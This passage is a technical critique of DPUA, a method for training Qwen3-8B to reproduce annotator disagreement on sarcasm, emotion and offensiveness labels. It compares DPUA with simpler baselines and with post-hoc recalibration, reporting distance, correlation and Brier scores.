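| Offensive, 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Normal, 0.55 | Weak | Moderate | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.21 |

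The average is 1.37, so training would make the second and third answers more likely and the other two less likely. The answer with the most accurate confidence doesn't score highest, because a better rationale can make up for a less accurate confidence. Neither reward directly requires the majority label, and the hesitant "normal" scores higher than the near-certain "offensive", which is defensible because annotators split three to two on the post.

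Before training, Qwen3-8B labeled the real post "normal" with 0.95 confidence, which would earn a calibration reward of 0.45. After training, it labeled the post "offensive" with 0.75 confidence.

### Where DPUA's improvement comes from

Lu and colleagues compared DPUA with simpler treatments of the same model. The figures are average total variation distances from the votes.

| Qwen3-8B | Sarcasm | Emotion | Offensiveness |
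|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.423 | 0.235 | 0.269 |
| Two examples in the prompt | 0.452 | 0.236 | 0.265 |
| Trained on majority labels | 0.216 | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Trained on labels, rationales and confidence, without DPUA's weights | 0.158 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| DPUA | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.160 |

DPUA comes closest to the annotators' votes on every task. But ordinary supervised training on the three-part answers already achieves 88% to 96% of DPUA's improvement over the untrained model, and the special weights and two rewards account for the rest. On sarcasm and offensiveness, even training on majority labels alone achieves at least two thirds of DPUA's improvement.

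Much of that improvement comes from better labelling. Before DPUA training, Qwen3-8B labelled about 48.5% of the sarcasm replies correctly, in a corpus where roughly three quarters are not sarcastic, and confident wrong labels put it far from the annotators' votes. DPUA raised accuracy to 85.6%. A model that always gave the majority label with complete certainty would have a distance of 1 minus the average agreement. Using the averages for the full datasets, that is 0.24 for sarcasm, 0.25 for emotion and 0.17 for offensiveness. DPUA's distance is well below this for sarcasm and emotion, so the model has learned more than the right labels. On offensive posts, its distance of 0.160 is only slightly better than perfect labelling with no uncertainty.

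Lu and colleagues also report that the correlation with the votes rose from 0.577 to 0.749 on offensive posts. This correlation compares the shares for each label, so a model that is always certain but usually right would also score well. Neither measure separately tests whether the model is less sure about the posts that divide people.

The comparison with prompting is weakened by the prompt's wording, which asks for a confidence based on "the clarity and completeness of the evidence", while the score measures distance from the share of annotators who would agree. The trained models learned this target from the annotators' votes, but the untrained model was never given it. The prompt's two examples, one randomly chosen text for each label, did not show how annotators had divided. On sarcasm, they raised accuracy from 48.5% to 55.8% but moved the model's confidence further from the annotators'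 share, so ordinary examples can improve labeling without improving uncertainty estimates. This result is little evidence about prompts that include disputed items, which Ni and colleagues found to have mixed effects.

The calibration reward also uses absolute distance. With so few votes, this can favour a forecast more extreme than the true share. Lu and colleagues evaluate with the same distance, so this bias wouldn't show up in their results.

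### What carries over to a new task

If DPUA teaches a general sense of what divides people, it should help on tasks the model hasn't trained on. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one task and tested it on another. In the table, "plain training" is supervised training on the same three-part answers without DPUA's weights.

| Trained on → tested on | Distance, untrained | Distance, plain training | Distance, DPUA | Correlation, untrained | Correlation, DPUA |
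|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion → sarcasm | 0.423 | 0.364 | 0.301 | 0.344 | 0.356 |
| Offensiveness → sarcasm | 0.423 | 0.243 | 0.265 | 0.344 | 0.348 |
| Emotion → offensiveness | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.244 | 0.577 | 0.599 |
| Sarcasm → offensiveness | 0.269 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.577 | 0.532 |

The distance fell in all four cases, but the correlation hardly changed in three and dropped in the fourth. A general increase in caution explains this pattern better than a learned ability to recognize contested texts of an unfamiliar kind. More caution still helps when a model starts out 95% confident about a post that splits people three to two, but it isn't the transferable understanding of disagreement that Lu and colleagues suggest.

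### Whose reasons the rationales give

Two people rated the rationales for 300 test texts from 1 to 5, without any reference answer.

| Quality | Untrained | After the supervised phase | Full DPUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 3.39 | 4.08 | 4.15 |
| Readable | 4.82 | 4.84 | 4.82 |
| Sound | 2.78 | 3.52 | 3.73 |
| Aware of uncertainty | 2.85 | 3.64 | 3.99 |

The rise from 2.85 to 3.99 is the largest of the four, and GPT-4o's own ratings also rose, from 3.10 to 3.91. Readability didn't change, so the raters weren't just rewarding smoother prose.

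However, they may have been rewarding a remark that the model adds whether or not annotators disagree. The instructions recommend words such as "although" and "however", and all three published examples of DPUA's rationales end by saying that some people may read the text differently. That was appropriate for these three texts, which all had an agreement score of 0.6. But a model that said this about every text would also seem aware of uncertainty to a reader who didn't know the votes. Separate ratings for unanimous and divided texts would show whether the model adds the remark selectively.

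The more serious problem is that GPT-4o had the annotators' votes but not their reasons, so it had to invent plausible ones. For the Trudeau post, DPUA's rationale suggests that some readers may take the comment as black humour. That could be right, but the two annotators who dissented may instead not have known that "soy" is an insult, just as the untrained Qwen3-8B took it as a hint at a youthful appearance. If they didn't know the insult, they would have needed a definition rather than an explanation of the joke.

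Lu and colleagues checked 500 of GPT-4o's rationales by hand and found that most supported the majority label and named plausible sources of disagreement. They also found that GPT-4o-mini's grades matched human grades 94.5% of the time. These checks make it unlikely that the training data was nonsense, but they can't show that the rationales gave the annotators' actual reasons, since nobody had recorded those.

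DPUA has one advantage over systems that choose the label before explaining it. The model writes its confidence after the rationale, so the rationale can influence the number. Someone could test whether it does by deleting the sentence about disagreement and letting the model finish the answer. If the confidence stayed at 0.75, the stated reason probably played no part in it.

*SHALA-LLM*, which uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm, gives more weight to items on which annotators disagreed more. DPUA does this only for the rationale. With three to five votes per item, this weighting will also emphasize some items that look divided only by chance.

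### Retraining against recalibration

Lu and colleagues did not try correcting the confidence of a model already trained on majority labels, which is the alternative that takes the least work. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* compares this correction with training on vote shares for the cyberbullying comments. It uses two copies of the text model DeBERTa that differ only in whether they were trained on majority labels or vote shares. Only 4.1% of the comments had five identical severity labels, so there was plenty of disagreement to learn from. The table gives the Brier score summed over all three labels.

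| Treatment | Brier score against the votes |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, uncorrected | 0.294 |
| The same model, temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| The same model, Dirichlet calibration fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| The same model, Dirichlet calibration fitted to votes | 0.144 |
| Trained on votes, uncorrected | 0.155 |
| Trained on votes, Dirichlet calibration fitted to votes | 0.137 |

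Correcting the majority-trained model lowered its score from 0.294 to 0.144, which is better than the score from training on the votes without a correction. Training on the votes and then correcting the model lowered the score by another 0.007. That difference was consistent across five runs with different random seeds, but it is small compared with the 0.150 improvement from correcting the finished majority-trained model.

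The correction computes new probabilities from the old ones:

$$q = \text{softmax}(W \log p + b)$$

A more flexible correction with about a thousand parameters reached 0.143, so the twelve parameters in *W* and *b* captured nearly everything a correction could.

With five votes per comment, even a perfect forecast has an expected error of (1 − Σ*p*ₖ²)/5, which is 0.096 for a comment split three to two. This limit averaged 0.069 over the comments. The corrected model closed 67% of the gap to the limit, and the model with both treatments closed 70%. The researchers note that the limit may be lower than a model can reach, since the text of a comment may not contain enough information to forecast the votes perfectly.

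On two other datasets, recalibration again achieved most of what retraining did. For irony, temperature scaling with majority labels closed 63% of the gap and training on the votes closed 67%. For abuse in conversations with chatbots, temperature scaling closed only 27% and training on the votes only 32%. On both datasets, the more flexible correction fitted to votes did no better than a single temperature.

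Both approaches can also score well on average while failing to identify which comments are contested. On the cyberbullying comments, the correlation between model confidence and annotator disagreement was about 0.12 whether the model was trained on votes or majority labels. Using the vote-trained model's uncertainty to pick out contested comments was barely better than chance. Alies and colleagues found that training on votes did far more to help identify contested texts. The results probably differ partly because their data included many texts with unanimous labels, which are much easier to tell apart from texts with divided labels.

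A single distribution can't represent differences between groups either. In the irony data, men's and women's majority labels differed for 26% of texts. The model trained on the votes matched both groups slightly better than the corrected majority model did, but both models matched men's votes better than women's by the same margin.

These results suggest that DPUA is missing an obvious baseline, a correction fitted to a few hundred votes. On emotion, Qwen3-8B trained on majority labels had a distance of 0.246, about the same as a model that always predicts the majority label with complete certainty. The correction might remove much of that overconfidence, but it couldn't write a rationale, so anyone who needs one would still have to prompt or train the model to write it.

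### The labels each approach needs

| Approach | Labels it needs |
|---|---|
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | A majority label for each calibration text |
| Correction fitted to votes | One individual vote per calibration text |
| Soft-label training | Preferably several votes per training text |
| A separate output for each annotator | Annotator identities and roughly 1,000 or more labels from each |
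| Crowd-Calibrator | About 100 votes per text, or annotators with over 2,000 labels each |
| DPUA | Three to six votes per text on 2,000 to 6,600 training texts, plus reference rationales |

Tao and colleagues' finding about single votes also held in the cyberbullying study, where a correction fitted to one vote per comment had the same Brier score as one fitted to all five votes (0.146). The researchers conclude that a platform can use the single labels it already has. This should hold if each label is one annotator's judgment. If the platform stored only majority labels, it would get the weaker correction in the table above (0.164 instead of 0.144).

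Training a network is more demanding than fitting a correction with twelve parameters, because a network with hundreds of millions of weights can memorize individual votes and the correction has too few parameters to do so. If each text has only one vote, the network may learn to be certain of that vote.

Annotators' own explanations would be better material for training a model to write rationales than GPT-4o's guesses, but few datasets include them, and VariErr NLI, which does, is small. Researchers who want a model to give their annotators' reasons would have to start by asking the annotators to write them down, since collecting more votes wouldn't supply those reasons.
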